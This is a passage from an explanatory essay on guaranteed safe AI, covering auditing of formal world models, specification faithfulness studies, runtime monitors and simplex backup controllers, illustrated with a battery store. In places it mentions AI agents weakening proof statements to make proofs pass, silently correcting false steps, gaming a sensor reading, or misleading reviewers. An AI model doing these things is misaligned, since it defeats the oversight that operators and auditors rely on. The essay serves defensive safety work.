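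Test data can also give a misleading estimate of ε. A single step can reveal a temperature outside the allowed range, but not a wrong probability. An error rate measured under the old thermostat may not apply once an AI is choosing the plans. Checking the model during operation can catch some errors in time to hand over to the backup controller. This makes a larger ε tolerable, but only for errors that give some warning.

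For a well-understood component, engineers can base part of ε on physics and the record of thousands of similar parts. They could also look at how often models that passed comparable tests later turned out to be wrong, if anyone has tracked this. For omissions like the exhaust vent, the estimate depends mostly on how carefully people who know the building have looked for what the model leaves out.

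## How people can audit a world model

Someone who knows the building has to read a battery model to notice that it leaves out the exhaust vent. This kind of reading is becoming a larger share of the work because AI has made proofs easier to produce. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that AI-written proofs themselves need little human attention because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the language model has to try again.

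Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but a mathematician can find out what Claude proved by reading only the final statement and the few definitions it needs. The statement is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

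Someone checking a proof about the battery store has much more to read, because its conclusion depends on the whole world model. Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program share. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether memory can run out and which operations can be interrupted.

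### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 of these libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

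According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that for 239 fuzz tests, the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). The proofs run to 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

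The guarantee covers only the test programs, so it doesn't apply to library functions they never call. It holds for a mathematical model of RISC-V processors and Linux, whereas most phones and laptops use other processors. It also doesn't show that the libraries give correct answers. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. Claude proved something stronger about the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, which OpenNET says matches the published standard.

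People can audit these proofs because the proofs are about things people had already written down. The fuzz tests existed before the proofs, and RISC-V has a public specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* uses a tool that mechanically derives the statement to prove from existing source code. AI models used the tool to translate 97% of a textbook's 1,276 formal statements into another proof language, with proofs that the translations were correct. A battery store has no source code, so someone has to decide what a correct model of it would contain.

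### A battery model with one variable too few

Suppose an AI drafts the battery model and uses a single variable, "temp", for both the sensor reading and the temperature of the hottest cell. Charging raises temp, the fans lower it, the controller reads it, and the specification requires it to stay below 50. With temp at 41 and the fans at half speed, the proof passes with an upper bound of 48. But the sensor is at the edge of the rack, and the hottest cell, in the middle, can be three degrees warmer, so the true upper bound is 51.

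An audit can begin with a list of every assumption and its source. The engineer then changes one number at a time and runs the verifier again, to see how wrong each assumption can be before the proof fails:

| Assumption | Source | When the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Charging heats the hottest cell by at most 1.2 degrees a step | Manufacturer's tests | At 1.4 or more |
| Fans at half speed cool it by at least 0.5 degrees a step | Measurements with clean filters | At 0.3 or less |
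| A fan breakdown has at most a 0.05% chance per step | Maintenance records | Above 0.1% |
| The hottest cell is no warmer than the sensor reading | None | If it is 2 or more degrees warmer |

The AI's draft never states the assumption in the last row, but makes it by using a single variable. To find it, the auditor has to ask what each variable stands for in the building and how anyone would measure it. In the heat equations, temp is the temperature of the cell, but the controller's input is a reading. Once the engineer splits the variable in two, the model needs a rule relating the reading to the cell's temperature, and the proof fails when that rule uses the realistic figure of three degrees.

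The temperature margins in the table depend on each other. If the hottest cell is one degree warmer than the reading, only one degree is left for all the other errors, and the proof fails once the heating figure reaches 1.3.

The engineer can also check the model by deleting an assumption and rerunning the proof. If the proof still passes without the cooling from the fans, something is probably wrong, because ten steps of charging without cooling could take a cell from 41 degrees to 53.

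One possible explanation is a contradiction between assumptions. Suppose one engineer assumes that both of the store's sensors read within one degree of the hottest cell, so they differ by at most two degrees. Another engineer has studied the log and assumes that they differ by at least three. Let A be the claim that they differ by at most two degrees. Since the model implies A, it also implies "A, or the cells stay below 50 degrees with the fans off". But the model also implies that A is false, so it implies that the cells stay below 50 degrees with the fans off. The verifier can prove any other claim in the same way.

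This can happen by accident when an AI translates a claim into formal language. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false claim became provable.

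An engineer can check that the assumptions don't contradict each other by looking for a complete example that satisfies them all, such as a real minute from the log with a value for each variable. But the assumptions may still conflict in other situations. If they conflict whenever a fan has broken down, the verifier can prove anything about breakdowns. The engineer therefore needs an example of each situation that the proof should cover. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that some teams already check for contradictory assumptions when they prepare training data for AI provers.

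Auditors can test a specification by altering correct results and checking whether it rejects them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a measure of completeness that counts how many of the altered results the specification rejects. At the battery store, an auditor could take a safe minute from the log, raise the hottest cell to 55 degrees and leave the sensor reading at 41. The faulty model cannot represent this case because it uses a single variable for both temperatures.

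Some mistakes are easier to see in a model's predictions than in its equations. If an auditor asks what happens when the sensor sticks at 30 degrees, the faulty model predicts that the cells will stay at 30 degrees however fast they charge. A technician who can't read the formal language would see at once that this is absurd. AI can search for such predictions, as davidad proposed in 2022.

A short proof of a result that took mathematicians a long paper to prove is also a warning sign, because it suggests that the formal statement doesn't match the one in the paper. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) asked AI auditors to look for short proofs or disproofs of difficult theorems.

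None of these checks will reliably find something that the model leaves out. A second team that models the same store without seeing the first model has a better chance, because it may include the exhaust vent or keep the sensor separate from the cell. The teams can then run both models with the same starting conditions and fan speeds, and investigate where the predictions differ. This works less well if both teams rely on the same building plans or similar language models. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system that formalises textbooks, warns that AI reviewers can share the same failures. It uses AI reviewers only to sort cases, and a human expert checks each theorem statement used in its evaluation.

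Finally, the auditor can trace each change to its author. The history might show that an early draft of the battery model had separate variables for the reading and the cell, and that an AI agent merged them just after a proof failed. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving. The auditor should therefore read most closely the changes that turn a failed proof into a successful one.

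The timing of the review matters too. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), an AI reviewer compares each target theorem with its source before other agents start proving it. The reviewer can report a mismatch but can't edit the statement. Reviewing first avoids wasting effort on the wrong theorem, but a later edit could still change the theorem's meaning. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), people reviewed the statements after the proofs were finished, because the system can revise statements while proving them. A battery model would need one review before the proving starts and another after it ends.

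### How often formal statements miss their meaning

Small differences in wording can completely change the meaning of a formal statement. "One fan speed is safe in all weather" is a much stronger claim than "in any weather, some fan speed is safe." *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a highest value. Swapping two phrases turns it into the claim that for every point there is a point where the function's value is at least as high, which is trivially true because both can be the same point. The proof language accepts both versions as well formed.

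Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often this kind of error occurs. They asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into the proof language Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked the rejected translations and confirmed that 54, almost a quarter of the 227, were well-formed but had the wrong meaning.

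Newer models do much better. When GPT-5.2 worked without the agent's tools, its own judge accepted its translations of only 21% of the statements. The same judge accepted 83% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A further review classified only four of these two models' 54 rejected translations as real errors. The best AI now seldom gets the meaning of textbook mathematics wrong, although the judges may have accepted a few bad translations.

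Specifications for programs have been harder. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 581 programming contest problems and asked for formal specifications instead of solutions. They tested the specifications on the contests' own test cases and on inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and other leading models on 51% to 58%. Some specifications left out conditions on the input, accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. Current models are newer and would probably score higher.

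Modelling an existing system may be harder still. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, which tests whether AI can write formal models of real software. Leading AI models scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In one case, a system that collects votes replaced old votes with new ones, while the AI's formal model kept both.

An AI may also copy a fault from the system it is describing. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models incorrect programs and tested whether the specifications they wrote followed the requirements or the faulty code. In two groups of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 38 specifications that followed the faulty code and 25 that were only too weak. An AI that learned about the battery store from the controller's code could make the same kind of mistake, because the code treats the sensor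 reading as the temperature.

AI may silently correct a mistake instead. Cornish and colleagues introduced errors into 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning and asked eight AI systems to formalise them. Many of the systems turned false steps into provable statements. Among systems trained for this task, those that formalised correct steps best were also the most likely to silently correct false ones. General-purpose models did this less often. Silent correction would harm an audit because an engineer's false belief about the fans might never appear in the model for anyone to question.

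### What reviewers catch

Experts also miss errors. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements of the main theorems from 50 recent papers, and mathematicians with experience of Lean reviewed each one in depth. AI auditors then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. For another seven, the auditors found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Browning and colleagues knew of no further errors in the weeks after release.

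Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and it ruled out repeats. But it didn't require the result to include all the common elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would have met it. An automated test found the gap by altering outputs.

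*Paper2Lean* reports that four specialists in mathematical optimisation checked 20 papers that AI had formalised and proved in full, with two specialists examining each paper. They found 21 unfaithful statements in seven of the papers, all of which had passed the proof checker. This shows that experts can find errors that a proof checker can't, but it doesn't show how many errors both reviewers missed.

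AI judges are also useful but unreliable. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, an AI judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that tests had caught. Zhang and colleagues' two AI judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases, while two human reviewers agreed with each other in 76% to 91% of cases, depending on the pair. A sensible rule for a safety proof would be to investigate any objection from a person or an AI, even if most reviewers are satisfied.

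Comparing the errors found by two independent reviewers also gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a battery model and the other finds 10, 8 of which the first also found. The second reviewer has then found two thirds of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the errors, the model has about 15, of which the two have found 14. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as the merged sensor variable might be.

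These experts all reviewed mathematics or code, usually with a text explaining what the formal statement should mean, whereas a battery engineer has to compare the model with a building. None of these studies measures how well people do that. One could test it directly by planting known mistakes in a model of real equipment and counting how many the experts find.

### How much can people review?

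An expert can't review a large model quickly, even if they don't have to read any proofs. Suppose the battery model has 2,000 assumptions, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each one against its source. One review would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A model of a regional electricity grid with a million assumptions would take 250,000 hours.

Even if a very good review leaves each of the model's 2,000 assumptions with only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 86%, assuming the errors are independent. Most of these errors would do no harm, so reviewers should spend their time on the assumptions that matter most to safety. The verifier can list the assumptions that a proof uses, and the margins show which of them have little room for error.

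Reusing parts that others have checked also saves work. Browning and colleagues took definitions from Lean's public mathematics library wherever they could, because its community had reviewed them. Engineers could share a well-tested model of a common fan in the same way, though each building would still need its own check for dust and badly placed vents. A fixed program could also translate building plans into the model. Tolmach and Klaus point out that when people find a faulty rule in such a program, they can correct all the translations that used it at once.

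Reviewing only what has changed since the last audit is faster but risky. An AI could redefine temp from "temperature of the hottest cell" to "sensor reading" in one line, which would change the meaning of every assumption that uses temp. Auditing software therefore needs to show people everything that depends on a changed definition.

If reviewers can't rule out that the AI that wrote the model is trying to mislead them, they have to choose for themselves what to check and which examples to look at.

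### Full audits and spot checks

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a scale on which level 2 relies on tests against models from the scientific literature and level 3 requires experts to audit the whole model. The level 2 spot checks take much less work, and a program can repeat them whenever the model changes. If AI agents rewrite the model every day, a full audit would be out of date before the experts finished.

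Random spot checks can estimate how common errors are but can't show that there are none. If 20 of the battery model's 2,000 assumptions are wrong, an engineer who checks 50 at random has about a 60% chance of finding no errors.

Comparing a model with accepted science has a different weakness, because a model can match the textbook and still be wrong about the building. The faulty battery model would pass, since its heat equations are correct and the standard equations don't cover where the sensor is. Tolmach and Klaus describe a real case. The SysMoBench team asked Claude to model Etcd, a program that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

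Spot checks are most useful for the general scientific parts of a model, which many sites share and the literature covers well. Local facts, such as where the sensors and vents are, need a full audit by someone who can visit the building. Dividing the work this way would make it manageable at a battery store. It would help much less with a model of an economy, where there may be no accepted model to compare with and nobody can inspect the whole system.

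### Tools for auditors

ARIA is paying for software to help with this work. Dalrymple's February 2025 call asked for interfaces through which experts could audit and edit models, revise them after a counterexample, and review sample histories. These reviews could range from a quick check that a history makes sense to a thorough search for failures. The software would also check types, which are labels that limit how a model can combine its variables. The modeller would have to think to give sensor readings and cell temperatures different types, for example, but the software would then prevent one from being treated as the other without a stated rule.

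Ammann's 2026 thesis adds plans for software to manage the work of many AI agents. The software should draw people's attention to hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and keep a record of abandoned versions as well as successful ones. When two agents' changes conflict, it should identify the constraint they violate instead of just showing the lines that differ. For example, it could report that the two changes imply incompatible sensor errors.

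Under Dalrymple's call, other teams in the programme were to rate the interfaces for relevance, usefulness and performance. Users can tell whether a tool is pleasant to work with, but they may not know which errors it has led them to overlook, so trials with planted mistakes would give better evidence.

One small experiment suggests that a good interface can help people judge AI-written code much more accurately. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several programs from a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. The user then chooses the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

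The same approach could work for world models. Suppose that when the sensor reads 41 degrees, one candidate battery model puts the hottest cell at 41 and another allows up to 44. The software could ask a technician whether the middle of the rack ever gets warmer than the display shows. The technician could answer by using a hand-held thermometer, without reading any of the formal model.

### Who should set the risk limit?

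Measurements can't determine how much risk the neighbours and the operator should accept. Dalrymple's October 2024 call offered £3.4 million for research on such decisions. The research was to cover ways to help representative groups deliberate about safety specifications and risk limits, and bargaining methods for disagreements they can't resolve. ARIA planned to spend a further £1 million on studying how the resulting systems affect society.

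The call suggests using societal risk curves, which are common in nuclear safety and aviation. Such a curve shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. A community might accept an accident that kills at least one person once every 1,000 years, but one that kills at least ten only once every 100,000 years.

The battery operator's limit allows a 1% chance of overheating in each ten-minute period. A year has 52,560 of these periods, so a store that used its full allowance in each would overheat in about 526 of them. If one overheating in 10,000 led to a fatal fire, such fires would happen about every 19 years. To reduce this to once in 1,000 years, the limit for each period would have to fall from 1% to about 0.019%. The half-speed proof's bound of 0.5% would then be too high.

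People at a public meeting could discuss one fatal fire in 19 years much more easily than a 1% chance that a cell reaches 50 degrees. But the conversion depends on the figure of one in 10,000, another assumption about the world that needs its own source and audit. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the community has agreed to ten times the risk it had in mind.

Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That would require people to revisit the specifications as they learn more. If an audit shows that the store can meet the stricter limit only by charging more slowly, the neighbours and the operator may both want to reconsider how much charging speed to give up for safety.

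## Checking the model while the system runs

Tests and audits can show that a world model fits the battery store in March, but it may no longer fit by June if the filters have clogged. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI therefore want a runtime monitor, a program that compares observations with the model's predictions while the system operates. This resembles conformance testing before deployment, except that the AI is removed from control if there is a mismatch.

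### One minute at the store

Suppose the hottest cell reads 41 degrees, the fans are at half speed, and each reading may be off by up to 0.2 degrees. The cell's true temperature is at most 41.2. Under the model, it can warm by at most 0.7 degrees in the next minute, to 41.9, so the next reading should be at most 42.1.

If the reading is 41.6 degrees, the monitor repeats the calculation from there. The model doesn't allow a reading of 42.4, so in that case the monitor switches to the backup controller. The cells are still far below 50 degrees, but they are warming faster than the rate assumed in the proof, so the proof no longer applies.

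Probabilities take longer to check. In the model, a fan has at most a 0.05% chance of breaking down at each step, so a single breakdown doesn't contradict the model. If the true rate were 0.5%, the fan would break down about three times in ten hours. Under the model, the chance of that many breakdowns is only about 0.4%, so the monitor could then raise an alarm. But by then the store would have run for ten hours with a breakdown risk of about 5% in each ten-minute period instead of 0.5%.

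### Deriving the check from the proof

An engineer who writes a monitor by hand may leave out a condition that the proof needs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the monitor from the verified model instead. Its main example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x. A controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, and runs again within ε seconds. The model allows any flow from −1, which drains the tank, up to (m − x)/ε, which would fill it in exactly ε seconds. A proof shows that the tank never overflows in this model.

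ModelPlex then asks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the new ones. That is hard to answer on the spot, because the model contains free choices, a loop and a differential equation. A theorem prover therefore simplifies the question in advance. Any part that is always true drops out. What remains is arithmetic about the measurements, and this becomes the monitor. With a plus sign for new values and t⁺ for the time since the controller last ran, the conditions are:

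−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, contains 95, and the controller runs every ten seconds. The first condition limits the inflow to 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.4, the level after ten seconds should be 99 litres. A reading of 99.5 breaks the second condition, although the tank hasn't overflowed. The check takes little computation because the program only has to put numbers into a formula.

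The proof applies as long as the check passes. If the system starts in a state that the proof covers, and every pair of successive measurements passes, then the model allows each step. The whole history is therefore a run of the model, and the proof covers every run. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of self-driving cars, says that the new state "inherits the safety proof".

This result covers the past, so ModelPlex adds two checks that act earlier. A controller monitor tests each command before it reaches the equipment and replaces any that the verified model doesn't allow. A prediction monitor checks whether the next state could become unsafe if the real system deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. For example, if the cells might warm 0.4 degrees a minute faster than the battery model allows, this monitor would stop half-speed cooling once the hottest cell could be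 at 48.9 degrees. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no safety guarantee is possible without some limit on the deviation.

They also warn that a monitor built from an exact model will probably switch to the backup "rather often", since real sensors and valves are never exact. To fix this, they add the expected sensor error, clock drift and disturbances to the model and prove safety again. The monitor then reacts only to larger departures from the model, but the proof must cover more cases.

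### Switching while the backup can still help

The simplest monitor would watch for the harm itself and switch controllers when a cell reached 50 degrees. This can work for software that can stop when it breaks a rule. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) explains that it fails in physical systems because nobody can turn back time and try something else.

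Suppose the backup controller at the battery store runs the fans at full speed and stops the charging, but the charger takes two minutes to wind down. During those two minutes, the cells may still warm by 0.4 degrees a minute. Quarter-speed cooling, which the AI would prefer, lets them warm by up to 1 degree a minute. The table gives the highest temperature the cells could reach under each choice, leaving out fan breakdowns:

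| Hottest cell now | Backup takes over now | One more minute at quarter speed, then backup |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| 48 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| 49 | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| 49.5 | 50.3 | 51.3 |

At 49.5 degrees the store still meets its specification, but the backup is no longer guaranteed to keep it below 50, so the switch has to happen earlier. At 49 degrees the gatekeeper has to refuse another minute at quarter speed, because the backup might not be able to recover afterwards.

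In the simplex architecture, a trusted backup controller can take over from a more capable one. Traditionally, engineers prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds a sequence of commands to follow it. A decision module uses the system model to check that the combined sequence is safe and ends with a command that can safely continue forever, such as keeping a car parked at the roadside.

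If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed. The system therefore always has a checked sequence to follow, even if both controllers contain mistakes, provided that the first stored sequence is safe and the model is accurate.

At the battery store, the earlier gatekeeper rejected ten minutes at quarter speed because the cells might reach 51 degrees. A gatekeeper that checks only the next minute and the way back can approve quarter speed at 41 degrees, again at 42, and so on up to 48. Even if the cells warm as fast as the model allows, the AI gets eight minutes at quarter speed before the backup takes over.

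Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in simulation. In one test, twelve robots had to cross a circle without colliding. The decision module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots reached their targets. In another test, collision-avoidance software based on neural networks let two of three F-16s pass within 175 feet of each other. With black-box simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet, and with 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet.

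These results show that the architecture can use bad controllers safely, but not that it can tolerate a bad model, because the simulated aircraft obeyed the same equations that the decision module used for its checks. A small mismatch between those equations and a real aircraft's motion would be enough to eliminate a margin of half a foot.

### False alarms and late alarms

A monitor has to allow for sensor error, and a larger allowance delays detection. Suppose the random error in each comparison at the battery store follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, and the errors are independent from minute to minute. A clogged filter then makes the cells warm by 1.1 degrees a minute at half speed, instead of the 0.7 that the model allows. The operator can choose how far a reading must exceed the predicted limit before the monitor raises an alarm:

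| Excess that triggers an alarm | False alarms | Average time to detect the clogged filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 degrees | 33 a day | 2 minutes |
| 0.6 degrees | 2 a day | 6 minutes |
| 0.8 degrees | 1 every three weeks | 44 minutes |

The false-alarm figures are for cells that always warm as fast as the model allows, so a real store would have fewer, but none of the three settings is attractive. Cells that start at 41 degrees and warm by 1.1 degrees a minute pass 50 in the ninth minute, long before the strictest setting would, on average, raise an alarm. Thirty-three false alarms a day would leave the backup in charge much of the time, and staff might switch the monitor off.

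Combining several readings helps. If the monitor averages the excess over five minutes and raises an alarm at 0.36 degrees, false alarms are about as rare as in the last row. The monitor then has about a two-thirds chance of detecting the clogged filter at its first full five-minute check, when the hottest cell is about 46.5 degrees. That should leave time to stop the charging. The improvement depends on the errors being independent. A sensor that always reads 0.4 degrees too low would not affect the check, because the monitor compares each reading with the one before. But a sensor whose readings fell a further 0.4 degrees below the true temperature every minute would hide the clogged filter completely.

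Unnecessary caution makes a system perform worse, even when it isn't counted as a false alarm. In a simulation with four aircraft, the neural-network software kept them at least 5,342 feet apart by sending them on long detours. Black-box simplex let them fly closer to their intended routes while staying at least 1,600 feet apart.

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If the gatekeeper has only rejected a plan, the AI can safely resume control as soon as it proposes a better one. If the readings have contradicted the model, a new proof from the same model is worth little until someone finds out why they disagree.

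Slow drift is harder to catch. As dust builds up, the cooling at half speed might fall over several months from 0.7 degrees a minute to 0.45, which is less than the proof requires. No single minute looks unusual. If engineers refit the model to recent data every week, its predictions follow the drift, so no mismatch appears even though the safety margin is gone.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend also tracking lesser claims that support the main one. A self-driving car that often comes within a metre of pedestrians may have dirty sensors, even if it has never hit anyone. The battery operator could track the average cooling each week and call a technician when it falls to 0.6, before it drops below the proof's figure of 0.5.

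### What the readings leave out

Some failures happen too fast for any monitor setting to catch. If a defective cell can go from 42 degrees to burning in 30 seconds, a monitor that takes one reading a minute may miss the rise until the fire has started. More frequent readings help only if the backup can also act within those 30 seconds, which is impossible if the charger needs two minutes to wind down.

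The 2018 paper by Mitsch and Platzer has a related limit. The monitor can discard a bad command before it takes effect, but it can detect a physical mismatch only from its effects. In the paper's recovery theorem for such mismatches, the backup starts from the last state that passed the check, but at the store that state is already a minute old when the alarm sounds. The theorem also assumes that the equipment matches the model once the backup takes over.

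Other harms don't show up in the sensor readings. If the sensor is at the edge of the rack and the hottest cell in the middle is three degrees warmer, both may warm at exactly the predicted rate. Every check passes, and the hottest cell reaches 50 degrees while the sensor reads 47. The AI could make this worse without intending to deceive anyone. If it searches for efficient ways to keep the reading low, it may find that running only the fans nearest the sensor works well.

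How well a monitor can measure what it needs to check depends on the application. Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional navigation equipment can supply the position of a drone that must stay inside a permitted area. A monitor for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians, and finding them usually requires another machine-learning system with errors of its own.

Engineers can at least divide the assumptions up. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) says that a single monitor for everything a proof assumes is difficult to build, and instead uses separate monitors for parts such as the starting state and the equations of motion. At the battery store, dividing the assumptions would also give the operator a list of those that nothing monitors, such as assumptions about the temperature in the middle of the rack.

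### A backup that shares the mistake

Black-box simplex doesn't require trusting either controller, but it relies heavily on the model. If the battery model leaves out the exhaust vent next to the air intake, it overestimates how well the fans cool the cells. The AI's plan and the stored backup plan may then both let the cells get too hot, because the decision module checked both plans with the same wrong equations. Bloomfield and Rushby object that guards of this kind do no good if they check safety against a faulty model.

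A backup is more useful if it depends on fewer assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose backup system has its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings, and fewer safety rules to maintain. The battery store could have a backup whose proof relies only on the charger stopping, not on the fans. Without any cooling, the cells could warm by 1.2 degrees in the AI's last minute of control and by 2.4 more while the charger winds down, so the AI would have to give up control at 46.4 degrees instead of 48.2.

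The operator loses some charging time as a result, but a missing vent or a broken fan could no longer make the backup fail. It could still fail if the charger didn't disconnect or if a cell produced heat after charging stopped. The backup can also cause harm if a hospital is relying on the batteries during a power cut, because disconnecting them may be more dangerous than letting them get warm.

### Guarantees that expire

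Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period rather than for its whole life. When the period ends, the AI must pass verification again, or else it shuts down or enters a safe mode. Short periods are easier to verify because uncertainty has less time to grow, but the next proof has to be ready sooner. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says this trade-off will vary between applications, and uses black-box simplex to argue that even very short guarantees can be useful.

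Renewal replaces an old starting point with a new measurement. If the cells warmed less than the worst case allowed, the next ten-minute proof can start from their actual temperature. But renewal doesn't fix a mistake in the model. If the model omits the exhaust vent, each new certificate will have the same flaw, and the small risks that the proofs allow will keep adding up.

A renewal is therefore more useful if it requires new evidence about the model. The operator could let the approval lapse after 30 days unless a technician has inspected the filters and measured the cooling again.

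Engineers already use a system's operating record to justify confidence in it over longer periods. In a method that Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping, they start with strong reasons to believe that the system has few or no faults. Given that confidence, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. If a fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure could be enough to justify that year, and the first year's record then supports the second. Early users bear more risk, and the method fails if conditions change. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider it infeasible to establish the initial confidence for machine learning, so the method would suit a conventional backup controller better than the AI that the backup replaces.

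### Does monitoring concede the point?

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee, but he also calls it an excellent idea.

The guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring whether it is right doesn't cast doubt on the proof. The objection would be a strong one if the guarantee were unconditional. Software engineers faced the same situation before the term "guaranteed safe AI" existed. They can prove that a component works given certain inputs, but can't know what inputs it will get until someone installs it. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues therefore verify the component first and monitor its surroundings afterwards in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016).

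The proof also improves the monitor. Without a proof, an engineer has to guess which readings matter and how early to react. ModelPlex derives the monitor's conditions from the model that the proof covers, and black-box simplex checks whether there is still time to recover. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposes looking, during design, for assumptions that are sufficient for the guarantee and that the system can check efficiently as it runs. These may be stricter than the proof needs. For the battery store, the proof might only need the fans to remove 5 degrees over ten minutes, but requiring 0.5 degrees every minute reveals a problem sooner.

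Hatfield-Dodds is still partly right, because a passing check shows only that the assumptions have held so far, while the promise to the operator covers the next ten minutes. A monitor and a sound backup can mostly make up for this when failures develop slowly, but they add almost nothing for a cell that can catch fire within 30 seconds. In that case, the operator has to rely on the tests and audits done before the system was switched on.

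## Modelling people, biology and open environments

The battery store is a favourable case for guaranteed safe AI, because engineers designed most of what matters there and can take it apart. Nobody designed human minds or viruses, and the internet had so many builders that nobody has a model of the whole. Proponents answer that a model can leave open whatever it can't predict. Whether that is enough depends on how much the model has to leave open.

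### A set of behaviours for each person

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include people. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. For each person, the modeller defines a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every combination of behaviours, taking one from each person's set. The modeller doesn't have to predict what each person will do, as long as that person's set includes it.

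Take the plan to run the fans at half speed for ten minutes, starting at 41 degrees. The cells warm by at most 0.7 degrees a minute with the fans on and 1.2 with them off. Suppose an open door reduces the cooling by 0.1 degrees a minute. If no fan breaks down, the highest possible temperatures are:

| What the staff may do during the ten minutes | Highest temperature | Provable limit on the risk |
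|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the cooling | 48 | 0.5% |
| Prop a door open | 49 | 0.5% |
| Switch the fans off for up to three minutes | 49.5 | 0.5% |
| Both of these | 50.2 | 100% |
| Switch the fans off for all ten minutes | 53 | 100% |

The 0.5% is the allowance for fan breakdowns. The limit jumps to 100% because the model assigns no probabilities to what the staff do. If any permitted combination of their actions could overheat the cells, the verifier has to assume it happens. Here two ordinary habits are enough, though each is safe without the other.

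The modeller could add a probability. If records show that the staff do both things in at most one ten-minute period in 500, the total risk is at most 0.5% + 0.2%, and the plan passes. But those records come from before the AI ran the fans, and the staff may respond differently to the AI. Locking the fan switch would be better because it removes the behaviour from the set.

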